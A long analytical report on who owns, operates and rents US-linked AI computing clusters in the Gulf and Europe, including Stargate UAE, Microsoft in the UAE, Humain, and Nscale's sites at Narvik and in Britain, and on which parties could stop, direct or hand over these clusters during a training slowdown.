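# Who controls US-built AI clusters in the Gulf, Europe and other allied countries

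## What does it mean to control a computing cluster in another country?

An AI computing cluster is a large number of AI chips in one place, joined by a fast network so they can work on a single task. US companies are building such clusters, or renting computing in them, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Norway, the United Kingdom and other friendly countries. Each site involves several parties. A local company may own the land and the building, a cloud company may run the machines, and an AI lab may rent them. The government of the country where the cluster stands (the host government) and the US government also have a claim.

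Who controls these sites became a practical question in 2026. In August OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause. That same month Dario Amodei, who heads the rival lab Anthropic, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. In this report, a "slowdown" means that the leading US labs deliberately halt or cut back the training of their most capable ("frontier") models. If that happens, their clusters abroad will still have power, chips and people with reasons to keep using them.

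### What a cluster is, and why it might stand abroad

Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that carry out many calculations side by side. Training a large model means splitting one calculation across thousands of them. The chips must keep exchanging results, so engineers pack them tightly into cabinets called racks and wire the racks together. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, a standard rack from the chip designer Nvidia holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat.

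Electrical power is the usual measure of a cluster's size. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in the world at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. That figure covers only the computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent. A 100-megawatt site, which would hold somewhat under a thousand Nvidia racks, is large but no longer large enough to train a frontier model.

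US companies build abroad mainly to get power sooner. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt site in ten countries. A year's delay cost their US site about $550 million over its life, while doubling electricity prices cost it about $440 million. They estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, not counting any delay from the war in Iran, and an average of about 24 months in the United States. Times vary widely within the United States, and in northern Virginia the wait for a grid connection alone can be as long as seven years.

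Other writers give more weight to cheap energy. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the Gulf's abundant, cheap power with US permitting limits and grid bottlenecks. Marks, in *The Landlord Question*, an analysis of Saudi Arabia's plans, cites industrial tariffs there of about 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, against about 9 in the United States. But as Marks points out, those tariffs are for existing supply. The Saudi state is absorbing part of the cost of the new supply that big clusters need. Carnegie's ranking of speed above price looks like the better guide, although Carnegie warns that it rests on many contestable assumptions. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds two reasons for building abroad, which are local opposition to data centres in the United States and Gulf sovereign investors'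 interest in AI infrastructure.

Distance rarely prevents people from using a computing cluster in another country. According to Epoch AI's figures, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a long answer. A company can also manage a cluster from another continent.

### The layers of control

Control over a site comes in layers, the first of which is the land and the power connection. Whoever holds these can cut the electricity. Backup generators, typically diesel, might keep the machines running for a while, but they need fuel delivered by road. Cutting the power halts every machine and every customer's work together, and it gives no say over what the machines compute.

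The owner of the building can lock the doors, turn off the cooling and, when the lease allows, evict the tenant. According to Marks, Saudi Arabia aims to be this kind of landlord, supplying the premises and electricity and setting the terms of the lease, while its tenants bring their own chips, models and customers. Such a landlord has physical access to the machines but no password to log in to them.

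Title to the chips is a separate matter, and a more valuable one, since computing equipment makes up the large majority of what a site costs to build. The owner can sell the chips or pledge them to a lender without moving them, and can take them away when a lease ends. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advises on such deals, describes campuses where different borrowers finance different parts, and US developers who want to keep the assets in place while ownership and financing change. The same racks in the same hall may therefore belong to a different company a year later. However, an owner in California whose chips are on someone else's site needs either the landlord's cooperation or a court to get them back.

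The guards and technicians on site hold the keys and replace failed parts. Acting alone, they can unplug a machine, damage it or carry away pieces of it. Brookings notes that some standalone data-centre GPUs are portable enough to smuggle. These workers also live in the host country and are subject to its police and courts, whoever employs them.

Cloud companies handle most of a cluster's daily running through the control plane, often from another country. This software starts, stops and assigns machines. The company that holds it can lock out one customer and give the same machines to another within the hour without visiting the site, as long as the network link works and nobody has tampered with the hardware. A US company can therefore run the cloud inside a building it does not own. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, found this arrangement in Microsoft's partnership with G42, an Emirati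 AI company, and called the general pattern "hybrid sovereignty".

The tenancy contract gives the tenant a right to computing for a fixed term, during which the tenant chooses which models to train and which customers to serve. The contract also sets whether the tenant may sublet, what uses the operator can refuse, and whether rent is due when the machines are idle. Marks argues that a tenant cannot switch suppliers as an oil customer can, because its data and models sit on the landlord's property. Yet he told the business news service EnterpriseAM in October 2026 that a company with data centres around the world can move its work to another site with relative ease. These claims can both be true, because how easily a tenant can move depends on whether it has kept copies of its files elsewhere and has somewhere to run them. After strikes on its UAE facilities in March, Amazon Web Services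 said it could not restore data that customers had held only in one of its zones there.

Those files include the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has a copy can run the model. If a lab deletes its weights from a foreign site, it protects the model, but the cluster remains as powerful as before. A host that obtained the weights could run that version indefinitely, though it would become outdated without the lab's updates. How exposed the weights are depends on the other layers. Marks told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it.

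*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two grounds on which a government can claim authority over a cluster. The territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction over what happens on its soil, so the host government can regulate, tax and inspect the site. The nationality principle gives a state jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, so the US government can give orders to a US company about machines in Abu Dhabi or Norway. According to the paper, either claim gives a government control only if it has the power to enforce the claim, the company cooperates, or the two states reach an agreement. A host can also give up part of its authority by agreement. Estonia keeps copies of core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval. No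 Gulf state has such an arrangement yet.

### Stopping, directing and handing over

Control of a computing cluster can mean the power to stop it, to direct what it computes, or to hand it to someone else. People often speak of control without distinguishing these powers. A hypothetical site shows how someone can have one without the others.

Suppose a local company in a friendly country owns land with a 100-megawatt grid connection, builds a data center there and employs the guards and technicians. A US cloud company leases the building, fills it with its own chips and runs them from Seattle. A US lab rents all the computing capacity for five years and trains its models there.

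| Party | Stop the cluster | Direct its work | Hand it to another user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local landlord | Yes, by cutting power or cooling | No | The building, once the lease ends; not the chips |
| US cloud company | Yes, through the control plane | It can refuse work, but the lab chooses it | Yes, once the lab's contract ends or permits it |
| US lab | Its own work only | Yes, while the contract runs | Only if the contract lets it sublet |

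If the lab decides to pause training in the third year, it can stop its own runs that afternoon. But it can't keep the machines idle for good, because the cloud company will want a new tenant when the contract ends, and perhaps sooner if the contract permits. The landlord could cut the building's power at any time, but to run the chips for its own customer, it would need the cloud company's help or a way around that company's software.

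The answer would change if the landlord had bought the chips and only hired the cloud company to run them. The landlord could then bring in another operator when that agreement ended, so the power to hand the cluster over would lie in the host country. The answer would also change if the operator were a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, such as the British firm Nscale. The lab might then be the only American company on the site.

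Stopping a cluster is much easier than repurposing it, which means using it for work or for a user that its US builder or tenant did not choose. Any one of several parties can halt the machines, but running them takes power, cooling, working chips, software and staff all at once. A host country can therefore have considerable leverage even if it cannot train anything. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare its position to that of oil exporters. They argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing would probably be enough to do real damage if the host could credibly take it offline.

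Outsiders may also find it hard to tell who holds which power. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 cluster and Anthropic as its user, so one AI developer is using a competitor's machines. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody outside knows for sure who is using the computing at many other sites.

### Three meanings of "US control"

A politician who says that a foreign cluster is under US control may mean control by the lab, the cloud company or the US government. The lab's control comes from its contract and its model weights, and ends when the lab leaves. A US cloud company's control comes from the control plane, and often from owning the chips, so it can outlast any one tenant. The US government exerts control indirectly, through orders to US companies and through export licences and other conditions attached to the chips' export. Chavez judges that export controls confer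 "relatively limited ongoing control and visibility" over how anyone operates the hardware, and warns that the host country's sovereignty over the physical site may eventually override US influence.

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much influence Washington might have over foreign data centres through US companies. In their sample of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, US companies operated 18 per cent by number and 48 per cent by investment value. The estimate is rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, include planned sites, and identify no operator for 36 per cent of the value. "Operator" also covers companies that run a data centre and those that only provide cloud services in it, which this report treats as separate layers. The 48 per cent is best read as the share of investment where Washington could approach a US company, without assuming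 that the approach would succeed.

In ordinary times, the lab, the cloud company and the US government mostly want a busy cluster with American customers. A slowdown could divide them. The lab that pauses may want its old machines to stay idle, or at least not to go to a rival that has not paused. The cloud company needs revenue to pay for its chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity. Google, which is both a lab and a cloud company, would have both incentives. The US government might back the pause and order US companies to keep the capacity idle, or it might prefer almost any friendly tenant to an idle cluster and an annoyed host country. Much would depend on how the slowdown came about, because one lab's decision would not bind anyone else, and a pact among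 labs would not bind a cloud company that had not signed it.

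## Who owns, runs and rents the US-linked clusters in the Gulf?

The largest US-linked cluster planned for the Gulf is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American partners. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services already run data centres in the region, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity. Much of this capacity does not exist yet. The whole Middle East has roughly 1 gigawatt of data centres, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 in planning, according to figures from the property firm JLL cited by EnterpriseAM.

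### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, a planned site near Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres. Stargate UAE would supply the first gigawatt. The rest is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). G42 announced Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco on 22 May 2025, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), a notice on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae.

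The Emirati state largely controls the power supply. State-backed companies plan generation, transmission and much of the demand together. Two utilities, Taqa and the Emirates Water and Electricity Company, are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centres. The National calculates that Stargate UAE at full load would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now. The grid doesn't have that much to spare, so the cluster can grow only as fast as the state adds power stations.

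G42 is paying for the Stargate UAE buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is developing them, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). G42 therefore probably owns the buildings, but it is less clear who owns the land.

The partners announced in a joint press release, summarised in Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*, that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the site. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gave the planned size and listed the partners but did not name an operator. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that G42 would build the whole campus and that several US companies would help to operate it. The evidence that US companies will operate the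 site is therefore what the companies said they intended in May 2025, a year before the first chips arrived. It is also unclear how OpenAI and Oracle will divide the work, which matters because one of them will presumably hold the control plane. Oracle seems more likely to, since renting out computing is its business.

The biggest unknown is whether an American company or G42 is the buyer of the GB300 systems that Nvidia is to supply. In 2025 the US government approved G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. A July 2026 rule lets both G42 and the American partners bring in chips without a licence, in G42's case until April 2027. Stargate UAE resembles the hypothetical site in the previous section if Oracle owns the racks, but if G42 owns them, the power to hand over the cluster lies in Abu Dhabi.

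OpenAI is probably the main tenant, because it describes the cluster as the first international deployment of its infrastructure platform. The Commerce Department said in 2025 that the campus's computing was reserved for the largest US cloud companies and for approved cloud providers. Emirati users would reach the machines mainly as customers of those companies. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. Semafor reported in October 2025 that G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and three chip companies about the rest of the campus.

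### Is the first part of Stargate UAE running?

Since the launch, the partners have said that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in 2026, and for a time construction kept pace. In February 2026 the contractor ALEC told the Dubai stock market that the structures were up and that mechanical and electrical work was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. In May the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon". In June officials promised a first phase of 500 megawatts by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). They may have been counting other buildings on the campus, but the two figures are still hard to reconcile.

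Reports since then have been more cautious. The National wrote on 27 October that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed. In mid-November, Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence* still described Stargate UAE as under construction, which could also be true of a site whose first halls had opened. However, an opening would be a showcase for both governments, and neither G42 nor OpenAI appears to have announced one by early December 2026, so the cluster has no confirmed running capacity.

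There is no public count of the chips either. Al Otaiba announced the first delivery in his May speech and said that more would follow in the coming months. *Al Otaiba*, Ata's Gulf News report on the speech, gives no number, and neither government appears to have published a total since. All 35,000 chips allowed to G42 under the 2025 approval would fill about 490 racks and use between a quarter and a third of the first 200 megawatts. To use the rest, G42 would have had to buy more chips, which the July rule made possible, or its American partners would have had to import their own.

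OpenAI's models already run in the UAE. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi government launched a project to turn regulations into a form that software can read. The processing takes place on GPUs in UAE data centres, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026), so some of OpenAI's weights are almost certainly in the country. The newspaper did not name the site, and the machines may belong to Microsoft or G42, so the launch does not prove that Stargate UAE has opened.

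### Microsoft

Microsoft's clusters in the UAE are smaller than the planned Stargate UAE, but there is much better evidence that they are running. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country under licences from the Biden administration. The number of physical chips is lower, because some are newer and faster than the A100. The US government has since licensed another 60,400 A100-equivalents, including GB300s, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft unveils US$15.2bil AI investments in UAE* (2025). That brings the licensed total to about 82,000, but Microsoft does not seem to have said how many of the newly licensed chips have arrived.

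Microsoft refers to "our datacenters across the country" without saying which it owns and which it rents. According to a statement in Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft's plans*, Microsoft expected its capital spending on AI and cloud data centres in the UAE to exceed $4.6 billion from 2023 to the end of 2025. It planned more than $5.5 billion in further capital spending by the end of 2029. These figures don't show which buildings it owns, because capital spending also covers chips and servers, which a company can install in a rented building. Khazna, G42's data-centre developer, would be an obvious landlord, but no public list seems to show which sites, if any, Microsoft rents from it.

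The other layers are simpler than at Stargate UAE, because Microsoft appears to own the chips and runs Azure, its cloud service, on them. Microsoft could therefore stop its machines or assign them to another customer without asking a second American company.

Microsoft also owns a minority stake in G42. Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion for the stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The stake and board seat give Microsoft information and some influence, but a minority shareholder cannot normally overrule the person who controls the company. Abu Dhabi's government also depends on Microsoft. Core42, G42's cloud company, sells Emirati public bodies a cloud service that combines Azure with local controls over where data is stored and who can see it. More than 47 Abu Dhabi government entities use the service, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE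 pushes sovereign AI as regulated sectors accelerate adoption* (2026). Withdrawing Azure would disrupt the work of the government whose permission Microsoft needs to stay.

### Humain

Humain is the Saudi counterpart of G42, and its plans are larger and less settled than those in Abu Dhabi. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (September 2026) reported that Humain was going ahead with plans for more than 6 gigawatts of computing in the kingdom and hoped to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centres. Humain said the work was on schedule despite the war with Iran, but it is not clear how much of the 6 gigawatts is in service.

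Under an agreement with Nvidia, Humain plans up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips, according to UA.News' *从石油到人工智能*. Those chips would fill 250 racks and draw a little over 25 megawatts, only about half a per cent of the 6-gigawatt plan. UA.News is a weak source for these numbers, but they are consistent with the 2025 US approval, which allowed Humain 35,000 GB300-equivalents, the same as G42.

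These purchases don't fit Marks's description of Saudi Arabia as only a landlord. Where Humain buys the chips, it would keep them and the data hall after an American operator's contract ended. Humain has also announced partnerships with xAI, the maker of the Grok models, and with AWS. In a partnership, the American company may bring its own chips or rent Humain's, so chip ownership would have to be checked site by site.

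### The people behind G42 and Humain

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president, and the chairman of the country's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. In the previous section's hypothetical, the landlord was a private company that its government might have had to coerce. Because Tahnoon holds senior positions in both G42 and the government, the UAE would probably not need a court order to obtain the company's cooperation. For the same reason, G42's promises to its American partners are about as reliable as the Emirati leadership wants them to be.

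Unlike an ordinary landlord, G42 might be able to run a cluster in the UAE itself if the American operator left, because its subsidiary Core42 already operates clusters in the United States. According to EnterpriseAM, Core42 is expanding a computing site at Lake Mariner, New York, from 18 to 60 megawatts, and in May 2026 it signed a 20-megawatt lease in Minneapolis. Its known sites are still far smaller than Stargate UAE, and much of what it sells in the UAE depends on Microsoft's software.

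Abu Dhabi also invests in the AI labs. In 2024 G42 and the sovereign investor Mubadala set up MGX, an investment company that now holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The size of these stakes is mostly unknown. When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, no Gulf investor held the 5 per cent that would have required disclosure, according to EnterpriseAM. Stakes below 5 per cent carry little formal power, but they give Abu Dhabi a financial interest in the success of its prospective tenants.

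In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 planned to become a US company, mostly owned by US investors. The story, which Hindustan Times ran as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, cites people familiar with the discussions, who said Emirati officials had described the plan in recent months. The July chip rule gives G42 a reason to follow through, because licence-free access for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless both have become US companies or BIS, the US export-control office, decides otherwise. After that they would have to apply to BIS for an advisory opinion.

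BIS did not define "becoming a US company" in the rule. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it could mean moving the headquarters to the United States, placing the firms under a US parent, or changing who holds the shares. If G42 moved its legal seat to the United States, it would come directly under the nationality principle, so the US government could give it orders about its machines anywhere. With a US parent, those orders would pass through the parent to an Emirati subsidiary, whose managers would still be subject to Emirati law. A change of shareholders alone might have little effect, because founders often keep most of the votes after selling most of the shares, and the reported plan covers ownership but does not mention votes. In all three cases, Khazna's buildings would stay where they are and run on Emirati electricity.

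Park expects Abu Dhabi to keep its present status without restructuring, and neither G42 nor Core42 appears to have announced a change by early December 2026. Her view seems sound as long as Washington looks likely to extend the deadline. Tahnoon's ties to President Donald Trump make an extension harder to predict. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family had recently started. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, while Democrats in Congress have questioned whether the deal influenced the chip approvals.

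Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, founded Humain in May 2025 and still backs it. No reported plan would make it an American company. The $2.5 billion from outside investors could give foreigners a share in particular data centres, depending on how Humain structures the deal, but the Saudi state would still control the company.

### The attacks of March 2026

Iran has none of these layers of control, but it has put more US-linked computing in the Gulf out of use than any owner or host has. After US and Israeli airstrikes began the war in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March its strikes damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they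 hit the Bahrain site because it helped provide intelligence to the US military, but no independent evidence for this claim has come to light.

AWS's website still showed disruption to its services in the region in September, six months after the damage. That month the company also said, as mentioned in the previous section, that it could not restore single-zone data. A zone is a group of data centres that AWS keeps separate from its others, so that one failure does not take down everything. Customers with copies in another zone or another country could recover, but for those without copies the loss appears to be permanent. A missile strike can destroy the machines, unlike a landlord's power cut, which can be reversed. Neither AWS nor the UAE had any control over the attack. However, an attacker can only stop a cluster, and Iran gained no ability to direct the work or to hand the chips to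 someone else.

Iran has threatened Stargate UAE as well. In April its armed forces released a video that named the cluster as a potential target and included a map of its location. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and had come under attack. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned that data centres across the region could be targets if the fighting resumed.

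The UAE has begun to revise its plans for the 5-gigawatt project in response, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. Four of them said it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power, and three people said the new design included missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. Two people expected the first phase to continue on its present site with some added protection. All the sources were anonymous, and G42 said work on the campus was progressing as planned.

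A dispersed campus would be harder to destroy, but it would involve the Emirati state more deeply in each site. Every new location would need its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, as well as protection from the country's air defences. An American operator would rely on the UAE for that protection as well as for electricity. According to The National, splitting a cluster can also reduce its performance, because large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

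The table shows who owns, runs and rents each site as of the latest date for which there is evidence. "Unclear" means the public evidence does not settle the point.

| Site | Land and building | Chips | Operator | Tenant | Size announced | Size running | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Building: probably G42, through Khazna; land unclear | Unclear | OpenAI and Oracle, as announced | Probably OpenAI | 1 GW, with 200 MW due in 2026 | None confirmed | Early December 2026 |
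| Rest of the UAE-US AI Campus | G42 to build; land unclear | Unclear | US companies with G42, as planned | US hyperscalers and approved cloud companies, as planned | Up to 4 GW | None | October 2026 |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Unclear which sites it owns or rents | Microsoft | Microsoft | Azure customers | Licences for about 82,000 A100-equivalents | 21,500 A100-equivalents in the country | November 2025 |
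| AWS in the UAE | Unclear | Probably AWS | AWS | Cloud customers | Unclear | Disrupted; strikes damaged two data centres | September 2026 |
| AWS in Bahrain | Unclear | Probably AWS | AWS | Cloud customers | Unclear | Disrupted; strikes damaged one data centre | September 2026 |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Probably Humain | Humain, for the chips it buys | Unclear | Unclear | More than 6 GW | Unclear | September 2026 |

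## Who owns, runs and rents the US-linked clusters in Norway, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe?

In the best-documented European cases, a private company is building the clusters, whereas state-backed companies are building most of the planned capacity in the Gulf. Nscale, a London-based neocloud, is developing clusters at Narvik in Norway and Sines in Portugal and has planned others in the UK, and US companies rent the machines from it. OpenAI was the most prominent tenant at first, but by April 2026 it had stepped back from direct deals in Norway and the UK. Microsoft took over the Norwegian capacity, and Google reportedly took capacity in London.

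### Narvik from the launch to April 2026

Nscale, OpenAI and Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company, announced Stargate Norway on 31 July 2025. They planned a 230-megawatt site at Kvandal, just outside Narvik in northern Norway, where hydropower is plentiful and cheap. It was to hold 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026 and might later grow by 290 megawatts. But in the launch statement, Nscale (2025) said that it and Aker had committed about $1 billion to a first phase of only 20 megawatts, and that the site could grow as customers signed contracts. It called OpenAI an "initial offtaker", or first customer, but did not mention a signed lease. According to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI discussed capacity with Nscale but never concluded an agreement.

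Aker supplied the land. A merger filing with Konkurransetilsynet (2025), Norway's competition authority, lists nine Aker companies that owned possible sites, at least some of them through an 80 per cent stake in a firm called Powered Land. Aker (2025) agreed to put all its Narvik sites into a 50/50 joint venture with Nscale. They completed the deal in October 2025, when Aker also took a 9.3 per cent stake in Nscale.

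Microsoft already had a large contract at Narvik when OpenAI was still negotiating. In September 2025 the partners signed a five-year contract with Microsoft worth about $6.2 billion, with chips to arrive in stages from 2026, according to an Aker notice carried by FinancialReports. The following month Nscale said the order was for about 52,000 GB300 chips.

In March 2026 Aker exchanged its half of the joint venture for more Nscale shares. Nscale would own the whole venture, and Aker expected its stake in Nscale to rise to about 27.3 per cent, according to Datacenter Forum. Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, kept his seat on Nscale's board. Aker's half share had probably let it block major decisions at the site, and the exchange replaced that share with a larger minority stake in the company that owns the site.

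On 14 April 2026 Nscale announced that Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at Narvik from 2027, on top of the first contract. OpenAI had expected to rent up to half the site, according to CNBC reporting cited in Mobile Europe's *OpenAI pulls out of Norway deal with Microsoft as substitute*. OpenAI denied that it was leaving Norway. A spokesperson told ITPro that Microsoft was an important partner and that "we will work with them to access compute in Norway" (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*). OpenAI seems to have changed its plan because of cost. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already promised to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, and that renting through Microsoft would count towards that sum.

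OpenAI would therefore be a customer of Microsoft, which is itself Nscale's customer. If OpenAI stopped its work in Norway, Microsoft would still hold the lease and could offer the machines to someone else.

### Who runs Narvik, and how much of it exists

Nordscale Operations, which Nscale and the Norwegian energy group Nordkraft set up in July 2026, is to manage the data centre at Kvandal and has its office nearby. Nscale holds 51 per cent and Nordkraft 49, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale, Nordkraft Form Venture to Run Narvik AI Data Center* (2026). Nscale describes Nordscale as a data centre operations company, so it will probably employ the technicians and keep the power and cooling running. It is less clear who will hold the control plane. Neoclouds often give a large customer whole machines and let it install its own software. If Nscale does that at Narvik, Microsoft will assign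 the work through Azure, but Nscale will probably still be able to cut off the machines.

In May 2026 Nscale raised $790 million in debt for Narvik from four commercial banks and Export Finance Norway, a state agency. Lenders to such projects usually take security over the assets, here the chips and buildings. If Nscale defaulted, the lenders might have a say in who took over the cluster. The Norwegian state would be one of them, separately from any emergency powers it has.

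Construction is well behind the original plan. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the building contractor Hent had contracts for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts and expected to finish in 2027. A photo caption in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) also gives 2027 for the first data centre. That rules out 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. There is no public evidence that any of Microsoft's chips are running at Kvandal yet.

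The three buildings would not hold everything Microsoft has ordered. Nscale planned to fit about 23,000 GB300s into 50 megawatts at another site, in Loughton. At the same power per chip, the first 52,000 chips at Narvik would need about 113 megawatts, and the Rubin chips would need more buildings. The May loan includes an optional $790 million for another 115 megawatts, but the lenders have not committed that money.

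Nscale's record elsewhere in Norway suggests that the 2027 date could slip too. Its smaller site at Glomfjord had only 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts in service in the autumn of 2026 and was probably half a year late, after a transformer fire, coolant leaks and restrictions by local authorities. ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* reports these details, relying on anonymous sources quoted by Datacenter Dynamics. It also cites Nscale's share prospectus, which lists a total of 55 megawatts running across five data centres, less than a quarter of what the company has announced for Narvik alone.

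### The option that Microsoft declined

On 5 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft would not use an option to rent more computing from Nscale. The option covered Texas, not any European site. Kalia reports in *Microsoft will not expand Texas data center deal with UK's Nscale* that it would have more than doubled Microsoft's contract there. Kalia's source said Microsoft had decided months earlier, before Nscale filed for its share listing in September, and that the existing Texas contract still stood. Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, also places the option in Texas, although the article's photograph shows the building site at Narvik.

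The size of the option is uncertain. Nscale announced it in October 2025 as a 700-megawatt second phase. According to The Insider's summary of a *Financial Times* story, Nscale has since told the *FT* that it was about 500 megawatts, on land of its own. The decision did not reduce Microsoft's commitments in Norway or Portugal, but it suggests that Microsoft will not take all the capacity Nscale can build.

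### Who owns Nscale

Nscale's parent company is English and will remain so if it lists its shares in New York as planned. It will become Nscale plc, and each ordinary share will carry one vote, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). Only Nvidia will hold a separate class of non-voting shares. Nvidia has a stake of more than 5 per cent through warrants, which are rights to buy shares, according to *Nvidia-Backed Cloud Platform Nscale Files For IPO* (Asianet Newsable). The other large holders are Aker, the investment firm Sandton Capital Partners and a trust linked to Nscale's founder, Josh Payne.

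Aker remains Nscale's largest investor. It held around 23 per cent in November 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026). The 27.3 per cent in March was a forecast, and new share issues may explain the difference. A company controlled by Aker's chairman, the Norwegian businessman Kjell Inge Røkke, owns most of Aker. This makes him the most influential shareholder in Nscale, which owns Narvik, but he cannot run the company alone with 23 per cent of the votes.

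Under the nationality principle, the US government can give Microsoft orders about its work at Narvik, but it can't give orders to Nscale on the same basis. If Nscale listed in New York, it would have to follow US securities law but would not become an American company. The US government does have indirect leverage over Nscale, which buys its chips from Nvidia and is building its largest projects in Texas and West Virginia. Microsoft and Anthropic account for up to $88.4 billion of Nscale's $103.4 billion in customer commitments. Nscale would therefore be reluctant to defy the US government over a site in Norway.

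Nscale's finances may be a bigger threat to the present arrangement. It lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million, and it had no committed financing for its $44.6 billion of agreements with Anthropic. The research firm Gartner predicts that 80 per cent of neoclouds will "cease independent operations" by 2030, according to Tech.eu. That forecast is for the industry as a whole, but if Nscale were sold or became insolvent, Narvik's chips could pass to a new owner, which could as easily be American as European.

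### Stargate UK and the site at Loughton

Nscale had a central role in two British projects that press coverage sometimes confuses. In September 2025 it announced Stargate UK with OpenAI and Nvidia. Nscale said the project would run OpenAI's models on machines in Britain, especially for "sovereign" work, where the customer wants its data and computing to stay in the country. Nscale also agreed with Microsoft to build what they described as the UK's largest AI supercomputer at Loughton in Essex, on the edge of London.

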